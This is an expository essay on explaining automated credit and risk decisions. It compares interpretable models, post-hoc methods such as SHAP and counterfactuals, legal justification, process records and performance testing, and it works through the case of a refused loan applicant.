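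This argument works best against imitations. It is weaker against a counterfactual that a program finds by rerunning the model, which is true of that model, and against exact SHAP values, which always add up to the model's output. Rudin criticizes even correct explanations for leaving out too much. In one example, a photograph of a dog was highlighted to show which parts a classifier used, but the highlighting looked almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

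Missing detail makes it harder to combine a score with other information. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and many may not know that the score leaves it out. Similarly, if Alex proved that one payment had arrived on time, the credit officer couldn't tell how many points to give back. Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and if staff mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms will contain an error.

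Rudin concludes that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. In data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

### A scorecard

A scorecard adds a few whole numbers. Rudin gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Prior arrests add at most three points, being 18 to 24 at release adds one, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. The sum is the explanation, and the person can check it by hand. They can also see that their risk would have been 50% at age 30.

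An algorithm chose these items and points from data. Methods of this kind look for the model f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × size(f)

where size(f) is the number of rules or terms. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a term only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. The scorecard version uses a smoother measure of error and allows only whole numbers from −10 to 10. Searching through the combinations is hard, but Rudin reports that specialised algorithms can solve problems with a moderate number of variables in minutes.

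### A generalised additive model

A generalised additive model replaces the fixed points with curves. As *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes it, the prediction is a sum of functions that each depend on one input:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a starting value and fⱼ is the curve for input xⱼ. If the model predicts a probability, a fixed formula converts the sum into that probability. Many versions add terms fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) for pairs of inputs that have an extra effect together.

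The invented scores from the SHAP example fit such a model exactly, so Alex's score can be read off term by term:

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value (the reference applicant) | 760 |
| Late payments | −38 |
| Short credit history | −4 |
| Late payments and short history together | −3 |
| Alex's score | 715 |

Unlike SHAP, the table lists the 3 points for the combination separately. Alex can add back 38 and 3 points to see the effect of removing the late payments, without running a counterfactual search. Leaving out the pair term would make the model even simpler, and the best such model would miss each of the four invented scores by only 0.75 points. The same curves apply to every applicant, so they serve as both a local and a global explanation.

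### A model that predicts named concepts first

Photographs and free text have no meaningful columns to add up. A concept-based model handles them in two stages, c = g(x) and y = h(c). The first stage, g, turns the raw input x into a list of named concepts c, and the second, h, uses only those concepts to predict the outcome y. A bank could use the first stage to estimate from an applicant's statements whether their income is regular and their debt is rising, and use a scorecard as the second stage. The explanation would list the concepts and their points. If the first stage had wrongly marked the income as irregular, the officer could correct that concept and rerun the second stage.

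Rudin describes a related design for pictures that uses examples instead of names. To identify a bird, the network compares parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It adds up the similarities to make its prediction, so the explanation is part of the calculation. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks that researchers had built them from.

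### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. The theoretical argument is that many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well, and if that set of models is large, it probably contains a simple one. This doesn't guarantee that an accurate interpretable model exists or that anyone can find it.

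The best-known test was a 2018 competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

That result is now eight years old, and black boxes have improved. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, including FICO's. One of the models was the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used additive model with pair terms. The table shows AUC, which for credit data is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

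| Dataset | Linear model | EBM | Best of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| German credit | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Use of in-car coupons | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

On the four credit datasets, the EBM came within 0.01 of the best result. The last column slightly overstates the black boxes' performance, because it shows whichever one scored best on the test. The gap was much larger elsewhere. It was 0.045 on the coupon data, and the EBM's typical error in predicting the noise of an aircraft wing section was 1.94, compared with 1.07 for the best model.

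By October 2026, the TabArena leaderboard had 99 entries. Several were new tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. The figures below come from *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of these models. Elo ratings reflect how often each method beats the others, and a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error on each dataset was than the listed method's, averaged across datasets.

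| Method | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4% |
| CatBoost (many decision trees combined) | 1,400 | 17% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 21% |
| Linear model | 988 | 34% |

These ratings imply that Kumo-Tabular would beat the EBM on about 98% of datasets and CatBoost would beat it on about 70%. So the claim that readable models are no less accurate no longer holds for tabular data in general. It may still hold for credit, since the best model's error on FICO's data in 2025 was only 1% lower than the EBM's. But the 2026 figures are averages, so they don't show whether the newest models have widened that gap.

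Researchers are improving interpretable models as well. The interpretable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025) matched every black box in the paper's main comparison on two datasets. On three others, it was slightly less accurate than XGBoost, another combination of decision trees. Choosing an interpretable model still takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs did best overall. But for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, the ranking of the other methods changed so much between datasets that a bank would have to try several. The methods that produced the most compact models took much longer to train.

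Some researchers accept that interpretable models are slightly less accurate, but draw the opposite conclusion from Rudin's. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model. It also reports that predictors built from post-hoc explanations of the black box were nearly as accurate as the black box itself. The paper concludes that an organisation can keep the more accurate model and still learn most of what an interpretable one would have shown. This argument is reasonable for studying a model's general behaviour, but it is weaker in Alex's case, because an explanation that is accurate on average can still be wrong about one applicant.

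Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. One would ban black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The FICO figures suggest the weaker rule would be more practical. A lender could escape the ban by pointing to its black box's lead of 0.002, but under the reporting rule it would have to show how small that lead was. Either rule would meet commercial resistance. COMPAS, for example, would be interpretable if its owner published it, according to its documentation, but the company would then have little left to sell.

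### Language models that are readable by construction

None of these models could hold a conversation with Alex, and the language models that can are far harder to read. One attempt to make them easier to read is to train a language model so that most of its weights, the numbers that connect its parts, are zero. With fewer connections, each one should be easier to trace.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests this on simple tasks. For each task, the researchers removed the parts of the model that the task didn't require and called what remained a circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When they disabled a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed, which is good evidence that they had found the right parts. They had difficulty keeping models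 readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in four models: a sparse model trained on computer code, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with 70 million weights. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary ones. But the sparse models keep only some ability to model language, and all four models are tiny compared with the commercial systems of 2026.

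Researchers have also given language models a layer of named concepts that predictions pass through. General text involves far more concepts than a loan decision does, and any information the named concepts miss must either pass through unnamed features or be lost. A bank could avoid this problem by using an ordinary language model only to extract facts, such as monthly income, from an applicant's documents. A scorecard would then make the decision, and the officer could check each fact against its source.

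### Readable to whom?

Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that interpretable models are understandable to someone who knows machine learning. Applicants who receive formulas and weights may not see how these relate to their own situation. Rudin's definition allows this problem because it requires only that a model be useful to someone or respect what experts know about the field.

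The bank can explain the model to applicants in plain language, and an interpretable model makes it easier to do this accurately. Günther and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and wrote a card for a refused applicant. The card says that the applicant should open a savings account and save 100 marks, and that housing and other credits make no difference. It also says that this advice holds only while the applicant has no checking account. Few applicants would guess that condition, and a bank that noticed it in the tree might want to remove it before refusing anyone.

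Some models described as interpretable are hard to interpret in practice. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked whether all models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally interpretable. An additive model with 20 inputs has 20 curves and could have up to 190 pair terms. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves in models such as EBMs are often too irregular to check meaningfully against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each pair term to a simple bell-like shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with them.

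### What a readable model can hide

The bank's rule, which approves applicants who score at least 750, is already readable, but it explains little because its only input comes from another model. Concept-based models have the same weakness. A scorecard may subtract points for "irregular income", but if a neural network decided that Alex's income was irregular, the hard part of the calculation is still hidden. Supporters can reply that people can check a named concept against the evidence, which they cannot do with a network's internal numbers. People can check whether income is irregular this way, but not whether someone has "financial responsibility", because that concept has no agreed test.

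A readable model also does not explain the rest of the pipeline, so it would be no better than SHAP at showing that a payment belonged to someone else. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for learning readable rules, warns that such rules may reflect bias or measurement errors in the data.

Rudin's experience suggests that readable models can help engineers find some of these problems. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The team made much larger gains by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. This process is good at finding errors that affect many records, but it could easily miss one wrong match in one applicant's file. Even if every record were correct, the model's curves would show Alex what caused the refusal but would not justify it.

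## The fifth view: justification, records and tests matter more than explanation

Holders of the fifth view think organisations should worry less about telling Alex what caused the refusal and more about whether it was a good decision. They want the bank to be able to defend its decisions, to keep records that outsiders can examine, and to test its system to show that it works. People other than Alex would do most of the checking.

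### Remedies other than explanation

When the EU adopted the GDPR, many people hoped it would create a right to an explanation. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, feared that the search for such a right would be "at best distracting". The relevant provisions protected trade secrets and seemed to cover only fully automated decisions, although courts have since read that condition more broadly. Even under a generous right, the person affected would still have to do most of the work.

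Edwards and Veale compare this with online consent. Websites ask visitors to tick a box accepting a privacy policy that few read and none can negotiate, so the tick mainly makes the data collection look legitimate. Edwards and Veale expect explanations to produce a similar "transparency fallacy". Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation, and those who do use one may have no power to change anything.

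Individual rights are also poorly suited to addressing group harms. If a lender's system treated everyone from one neighbourhood unfairly, each applicant would see only their own decision letter. The right to have personal data erased would not help much either, because one person's data makes little difference to a trained model, so a whole group would have to organise and withdraw their data together.

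Edwards and Veale therefore look to parts of the GDPR that do not depend on individual complaints. An organisation must assess the impact of a high-risk system before using it. If the assessment shows that a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the regulator, which can ban the system. Independent bodies could also certify the software, based on how developers built it or how well it performs. Or they could certify the whole process, including the people who use the software. Edwards and Veale would also give regulators and civil society groups the power to review a system as a whole.

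*Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) says that meaningful information about a system's logic is more feasible to provide than people commonly think, but that it may create only an "illusion of remedy". It also describes interactive tools as promising, such as those that let people try out changes to their credit score.

They acknowledge that their own remedies have weaknesses. Data protection regulators are short of money and technical staff, privacy seals have a poor track record, and impact assessments can turn into form-filling. In Alex's case, an impact assessment might reveal that the bank's system disadvantages a neighbourhood, but it would be very unlikely to find one payment attached to the wrong file. Alex is the person most likely to notice that mistake, but can do so only if the bank shows Alex the record.

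### What reasons do in law

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, ask why the law demands reasons for decisions. They identify four functions of giving reasons and consider whether machine-generated explanations given to the people affected can serve each one.

| Function | When a person decides and gives reasons | When a machine generates the explanation |
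|---|---|---|
| Better and fairer decisions | Expecting to give reasons makes the person decide more slowly and carefully | Fails, because a model feels no such pressure and makes no use of the explanation |
| Due process | The affected person can prepare a challenge and judge its chances | Fails at present, because the techniques give clues that only experts can interpret, and the organisation may have an interest in misleading people |
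| Human agency | Reasons treat the affected person as someone who deserves respect, and the decision-maker acts as a responsible agent | Fails for the decision-maker and is doubtful for the affected person, since a machine may be unable to show respect |
| Authority | Reasons make people more willing to accept the decision | Succeeds, perhaps better than a person would |

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues worry most about the success in the last row. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification, and evidence that GPT-4, then a new language model, could write coherent explanations of wrong answers. A 2017 survey of hundreds of papers found that research on explanations that show how a system works had levelled off or declined, while research on explanations that increase trust or persuade users had grown sharply. An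 explanation that served only the authority function would make Alex more willing to accept the refusal without making the refusal any better. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do more harm than good, though they admit they have no alternative to offer.

Their argument about better decisions treats the model as the only decision-maker. At Alex's bank, people chose the model and the threshold, and an officer confirmed the refusal. If the bank had to tell applicants that their postcode had lowered their score by 30 points, its managers might stop using postcodes before anyone complained. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations may influence the people around a model in this way, but they suspect the effect is weak and call for more research.

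The due process argument depends on what kind of explanation people receive. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues illustrate it with SHAP charts, which most applicants could not interpret. If a letter instead identified three payment records, Alex could understand it without an expert and compare the records with a bank statement.

### Whether the bank can defend the refusal

Górski agrees that technical explanations give consumers little they can use, and proposes replacing them with justifications. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, how someone arrived at a result, from the context of justification, the reasons that support it. A judge may start from a hunch, but the written judgment has to rest on facts and law. Górski thinks that XAI techniques often give applicants something like an account of which neurons fired in the judge's brain, which nobody asks for.

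Müller (2025) likewise thinks in *Deep opacity in AI* that someone refused a credit card by an AI system is asking for a justification. Müller adds that the bank could sometimes find the reasons for the refusal but chooses not to, and that in those cases the applicant's ignorance reflects the bank's power rather than a technical limit.

Górski argues that a justification should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connect them in a logical argument, so citing a score is not enough. Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinions, but a court that relies on one cannot justify its decision just by saying that the expert decided. Górski expects the same of a bank that buys scores from an agency, and argues that the right to explanation in EU consumer credit law is broad enough to require it.

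Applied to Alex's refusal, the distinction looks like this:

| Part of the decision | How the bank reached the result | What the bank would need to defend it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment records | Three late or missed payments lowered the score | Evidence that the records are accurate, belong to Alex and help to predict repayment |
| Threshold | 715 is below 750 | Evidence that people with lower scores fail to repay often enough to warrant refusing them |
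| Officer's review | The officer confirmed the refusal | Grounds for rejecting a smaller loan, and for relying on a four-month-old credit report |

A justification might have to meet a standard like the one in the EU's consumer credit rules, which require lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a person's finances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. (Alex lives in the UK, so a British bank would have to follow British rules instead.) If the payments belonged to someone else, they would still have lowered Alex's score, but the justification would fail. If the records were correct but the bank had no evidence for its threshold, Alex would still have grounds to object.

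A bank could refuse Alex for a bad reason and then search the file for a good one to justify the decision. Górski accepts that a language model could write a convincing justification from the case file and might include false statements, and suggests constraining the model with rules based on expert knowledge. Supporters of justification can reply that people can check an argument without knowing when someone thought of it. If the records are accurate and the lending policy is sound, the refusal is defensible whatever prompted it.

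This reply doesn't work for discrimination. If the bank refused Alex because of ethnicity, a respectable argument about late payments would only hide the discrimination. A justification therefore needs to come with a causal account, so that someone can check whether the reasons in the letter are the ones that affected the decision.

Górski mentions the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families, and officials relied on the results without further insight. A duty to justify each decision might have exposed that the officials had no reasons of their own, although with a modern language model they could have produced plausible ones in seconds.

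### Recording the whole process

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose that organisations record the whole decision process so that others can examine it. They take the idea from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. That law imposes no general duty to give reasons, and courts usually ask whether the process was correct, not whether the outcome was right. They check that the decision-maker considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts, did not leave the whole decision to someone else, and did not appear biased.

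A reviewer can answer many of these questions without understanding the model's calculations, by examining which factors the designers selected, what data they trained the model on and what information it received about Alex. Cobbe and colleagues want to apply the same method of review to any standard a company has to meet, not to hold private companies to public-sector standards.

Their framework divides the process into four stages and twelve steps. The last column applies it to the bank.

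| Stage | Steps | What the bank might record |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why it wanted to automate lending, and its right to audit the credit reference agency |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Which past borrowers the data covered, which models the developers rejected, and how they defined fairness |
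| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | How it trained its officers, what information the system used about Alex, what the officer did, and what letter Alex received |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What auditors found, what the bank changed, and who received which records |

The provenance record of Alex's refusal would mostly belong under "use". The framework also covers choices made long before Alex applied, such as setting the threshold at 750. Procurement matters because a supplier may later refuse to share information. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rent subsidies, because another company owned the system and protected its intellectual property.

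The records must show what happened, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure. Suppose the bank's procedure gave officers twenty minutes to review each refusal, but the system's timestamps showed that they usually took forty seconds. A reviewer who read only the procedure would think the officers spent far longer on each refusal than they usually did.

Recording everything would take a lot of storage, expose personal data and bury the important facts. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people likely to need them.

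Someone still has to read the records. Alex probably won't read the minutes of a procurement meeting, and an understaffed regulator may open the file only after a scandal. A language model could now help a reviewer search thousands of files, but the reviewer would also need the power to make the bank change something. Cobbe and colleagues accept that even useful transparency has limited effect without such controls. Reviewing the process also has the same limit here as in administrative law. A bank could follow and record every step correctly and still choose a threshold that turns away many people who would have repaid.

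Like the duty-based view, reviewability covers more than the model, and the same log could serve both. But under the duty-based view, the bank uses the log to write the statements it owes to particular people, including Alex. For Cobbe and colleagues, an explanation of the model is only one of the records a reviewer might consult, and the reviewer need not be the person affected.

Organisations could combine the two approaches through certification. Edwards and Veale mention a colleague's suggestion that a certifying body could require systems to include explanation facilities, which would avoid the dispute over individual rights.

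### Tested performance

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they do. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a position called reliabilism, which applies the same reasoning to medical AI. Its supporters hold that accuracy matters more than explainability, and that AI should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

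*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* similarly argues that clinicians can assess the development and testing of a black box much as they would a drug trial. To judge whether the results apply to a particular patient, the clinician can compare the patient's age or ethnicity with those of the people in the training data. This requires openness about how developers built the system, but no explanation of its output.

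Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues add a reason to distrust explanations of single outputs. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports their argument that users often cannot tell whether the explanation of one case is sensible and fall back on unwarranted intuition. If software highlights the kidney in a scan, for example, a doctor cannot know whether the model recognised the kidney or responded to something else in that area. But in a talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

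Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mostly affects data such as images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Entries in a health record, such as a glucose level, have a clear meaning, so a doctor can consider whether they should matter. A loan file is similar, since Alex knows what a late payment is.

The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* argues for both testing and explanation. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, often study unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date. An explanation may reveal that a model is implausible before anyone pays for a trial, but even a good explanation cannot replace the trial. The editorial treats accurate prediction, faithful explanation, user comprehension and patient benefit as different properties, and evidence of one does not establish the others.

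The case for testing is strong when the question is whether to use a system at all. A clear explanation from an inaccurate model could do a great deal of harm. Testing is much less helpful when Alex asks about one refusal. Suppose tests showed that 95% of the applicants the bank refused would have failed to repay. Among 1,000 people refused, 50 would have repaid, and the tests would not show whether Alex was one of them. They also would not show that the bank had acted lawfully, since a model can predict accurately by using a proxy for ethnicity.

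Lenders would also find it hard to get that figure. Researchers in a drug trial follow both the patients who receive the drug and those who don't, but a bank doesn't normally learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its evidence is therefore weakest for applicants like Alex. It could get better evidence by lending to a random sample of people who scored just below 750 and recording how many repaid. The results would also help the bank answer Alex's question about why the threshold is 750.

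## Do explanations say truly what the system did?

A justification can hide discrimination unless someone checks it against a true account of what caused the decision. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. It differs from plausibility, which is how reasonable the explanation seems to its recipient. If the bank blamed late payments for the refusal, Alex would probably find this plausible whether the payments had lowered the score by 41 points or not at all.

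### Why faithfulness is hard to measure

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that people mostly use explanation techniques on models whose true reasons nobody knows, so an explanation usually can't be checked against those reasons. Researchers rely on indirect tests instead. In one, they remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. This can create cases unlike any the model was trained on, such as a loan application with no income, and the output may change only because the case is so strange. Retraining the model without those inputs avoids the problem, but an outsider usually can't do that.

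*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) takes groups of models that perform about equally well and checks whether their explanations differ in the same way as their behaviour when an input changes. Neither LIME nor SHAP got the direction of change entirely right.

The definition also doesn't specify what "produced the output" means. SHAP and counterfactuals could be faithful to how the output varies with the input and still reveal nothing about how the model works internally.

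An explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model and still be uninformative. If the bank "explained" Alex's score by repeating that it was 715, the statement would be true of the model, but Alex would learn nothing from it.

### What a recipient can learn from an explanation

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this objection into a mathematical test of what someone can conclude about a model from an explanation that they could not already conclude from the output.

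Suppose Alex knows that the scoring model f belongs to a class of models F, such as decision trees with at most three levels of questions. The score rules out every model in F that would have scored Alex differently. If x₀ is Alex's data, the remaining models are

F_predict = {g ∈ F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

An explanation E may rule out more of them, which leaves

F_explain = {g ∈ F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}

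Now take a random sample S of other applicants and list every combination of predictions that the models in each group could make for them. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, the list for F_explain is shorter:

Pr over S of [F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S] > 0

Here |S means that only the predictions for people in S count. So if an explanation is informative, Alex learns something about how the model treats other cases, including a changed version of Alex's own file.

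How much Alex can conclude depends on F, as a model with one input shows. If Alex knows that the score rises with income in a straight line, Alex can work out the whole line from one score and the slope at that point. But if the line may have ripples too small to affect any decision, the slope at that point could belong to a ripple, and Alex could conclude nothing about the rest of the line.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several common techniques:

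| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope for each input) | Any differentiable function | A function whose slope is limited and changes gradually |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor (a rule that usually gives the same result) | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
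| Counterfactual that a search happens to find | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |

The proof for SHAP depends on how finely a deep tree can divide the data. SHAP values are built from averages of the model's output over many cases. A deep enough tree can assign any predictions to any finite set of applicants, using a tiny region around each one, without changing those averages. The same holds for additive models whose curves can be arbitrarily jagged, so a readable form solves the problem only if the curves are also reasonably simple.

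There are two exceptions. An anchor that holds in every case is informative even for deep trees. So is a counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest one, because everyone closer to Alex than the counterfactual must get the same result as Alex. Search programs don't usually provide that guarantee.

Collecting more explanations doesn't help either, since the negative results hold for any finite number. This standard is very strict because it counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. An auditor who saw the same pattern in 10,000 explanations would have good reason to expect it in the next case, even without a proof. Günther and colleagues leave such probable inference to future research and accept that uninformative explanations can still help engineers find bugs. The result matters more for Alex, who has one explanation and wants to rely on it. A simple model helps Alex only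 if Alex knows it is simple. If the bank used a shallow tree but kept that secret, Alex could conclude no more than if the tree were deep.

### When methods disagree

Engineers often run several explanation techniques on the same output, and the results may conflict. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 said they often ran into such conflicts. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy made refusal more likely according to one explanation and less likely according to another.

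The interviews led to six measures of agreement. The simplest compares the k most important features in two explanations:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. If two explanations share four of their top five features but rank only one of them in the same position, their feature agreement is 0.8 and their rank agreement is 0.2.

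Krishna and colleagues then compared six techniques, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of techniques ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which has 20 features instead of 7, and stronger still on news articles, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches of a picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

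In a separate study, practitioners and researchers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to say which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

These experiments date from 2022, but the problem remains. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them differently. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh.

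Two explanations that disagree can both be correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that methods often disagree because they compute different quantities. Alex's late payments, for example, had an effect of 38, 39.5 or 41 points, depending on the comparison, and all three figures are correct. In a model with stronger combined effects, the methods could also disagree about which factor matters most. The paper recommends checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and make the same comparison before interpreting a disagreement.

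Agreement between explanations is also weak evidence that they describe the system correctly. *XALIGN* (2026) treats it as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, which is sensible for deciding where to look more closely. But in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, LIME tended to name the same dominant feature for every model, while SHAP picked up differences between them. When LIME gives the same answer for several models, the reason might be a limitation of LIME rather than a similarity between the models.

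Explanations can also disagree when the technique stays the same and the model changes. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared pairs of models that made identical predictions, with 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons, the two models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. In one example, two models both rated a defendant high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions for one model and age for the other.

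Both explanations may be faithful, because the models could differ in their underlying scores and on the altered inputs that SHAP uses, even though they agreed on the yes-or-no predictions in the data. "Late payments mattered most" may be true of the agency's model and false of another model that would also have refused the loan, so Alex can't rely on it to predict how the next lender will assess the application.

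### The $14,000 balance

In their paper on Explanation Cards, Günther and colleagues apply these ideas to a bank's letter refusing a loan. The applicant is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so that she can reapply at 34 with the extra $10,000.

Suppose the counterfactual advice is true of the model, so the bank would have approved her with a balance of $14,000 and everything else unchanged. Her plan also depends on her assumptions that a larger balance would work too, and that a higher income and being two years older won't matter. She might also assume that the bank would give similar people the same advice.

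Let f be the model's score, t the threshold for approval, x₀ her current data, and x_C the counterfactual. Then f(x₀) < t ≤ f(x_C).

**Monotonicity.** More of the same change keeps the approval. For her balance, feature j, this means

f(x_C + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0

where eⱼ raises the balance by one dollar and leaves everything else alone. The condition would fail if the model approved her at $14,000 and refused her at $16,000. No loan officer would write such a rule, but a model that combines many decision trees can learn one by accident. Günther and colleagues show a random forest, a model of this kind, that predicts whether people have high incomes. In one case, increasing someone's working hours beyond the counterfactual reversed the favourable prediction.

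**Stability of the counterfactual.** Small changes in any of her details keep the approval. Formally, there are lower limits l and upper limits u, with l < x_C < u, such that

f(x) ≥ t for every x with l < x < u

These limits form a box around the counterfactual. The formal condition requires only that some box exists, however small, so she needs to know its size. If the box covers ages 31 to 33 and she is 34 by the time she has saved the money, the model may refuse her again even though the condition holds.

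**Stability around the input.** The same change works for people like her. There are limits with l < x₀ < u such that

f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)) for every x with l < x < u

The bank refuses every applicant in a box around her present data, but would approve each of them with an extra $10,000. The condition would fail if every box around her data, however small, included an applicant whom the bank would still refuse with the extra $10,000. The advice would then depend on her exact figures.

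Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative if she knows only that the score varies continuously. Monotonicity alone doesn't help, because it applies only to people with exactly her age and income, and a random sample would almost certainly contain no such people. Either kind of stability makes the counterfactual informative.

### What an Explanation Card adds

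An Explanation Card gives the explanation and the limits within which the recipient can rely on it. The bank has the model, so it can calculate these limits and write them in plain language. This is easy for a decision tree, because each approval comes at the end of a path of yes-or-no questions, and the answers along that path define the limits.

A card for the applicant might show that the advice holds if she is between 31 and 33, earns $48,000 to $60,000 and has a balance above $14,000. (These limits are invented.) She would see that her plan takes too long, and could try to save faster or ask the bank about applicants aged 34.

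On one of the paper's own cards, the advice for someone with a predicted low income is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. The advice holds only if the person's education does not exceed a master's degree, and few people would guess that a doctorate might invalidate it.

Cards for SHAP are more technical. In the paper's example, a doctor uses a model to predict heart disease. A chart of many patients shows that the SHAP value for age rises with age, so the doctor concludes that a patient's predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. But for one patient in the paper, the predicted risk falls as age increases. Changing the age also changes the SHAP values of other features, which the chart does not show.

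The card therefore shows the 50 most similar patients and adds a band around the chart. A program draws the band by varying each patient's age, keeping everything else fixed, and recording the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The doctor can read the chart in the intuitive way if the band is narrow, but can learn little from it about how age affects the prediction if the band is wide.

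A theorem partly supports this approach. Suppose that, among similar patients, each feature's SHAP value depends almost entirely on that feature, which leaves at most ε of the value's variance unexplained. An additive model then approximates the original for these patients with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With 10 features and an ε of 0.0001, the root mean squared error is at most 0.1.

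A card cannot make an unstable explanation stable. If the applicant's box ended on her 33rd birthday, she would get a warning from the card but no better advice. The card also describes the current model, which the bank may have replaced by the time she reapplies.

Günther and colleagues calculated the boxes for single decision trees, and a bank with a more complex model would find this harder. They have not yet tested whether people understand the cards. The bank also writes its own card, so someone independent would need to check it. Still, the card is a clear improvement on the counterfactual alone, because the bank is much better placed than the applicant to find out where its advice stops working.

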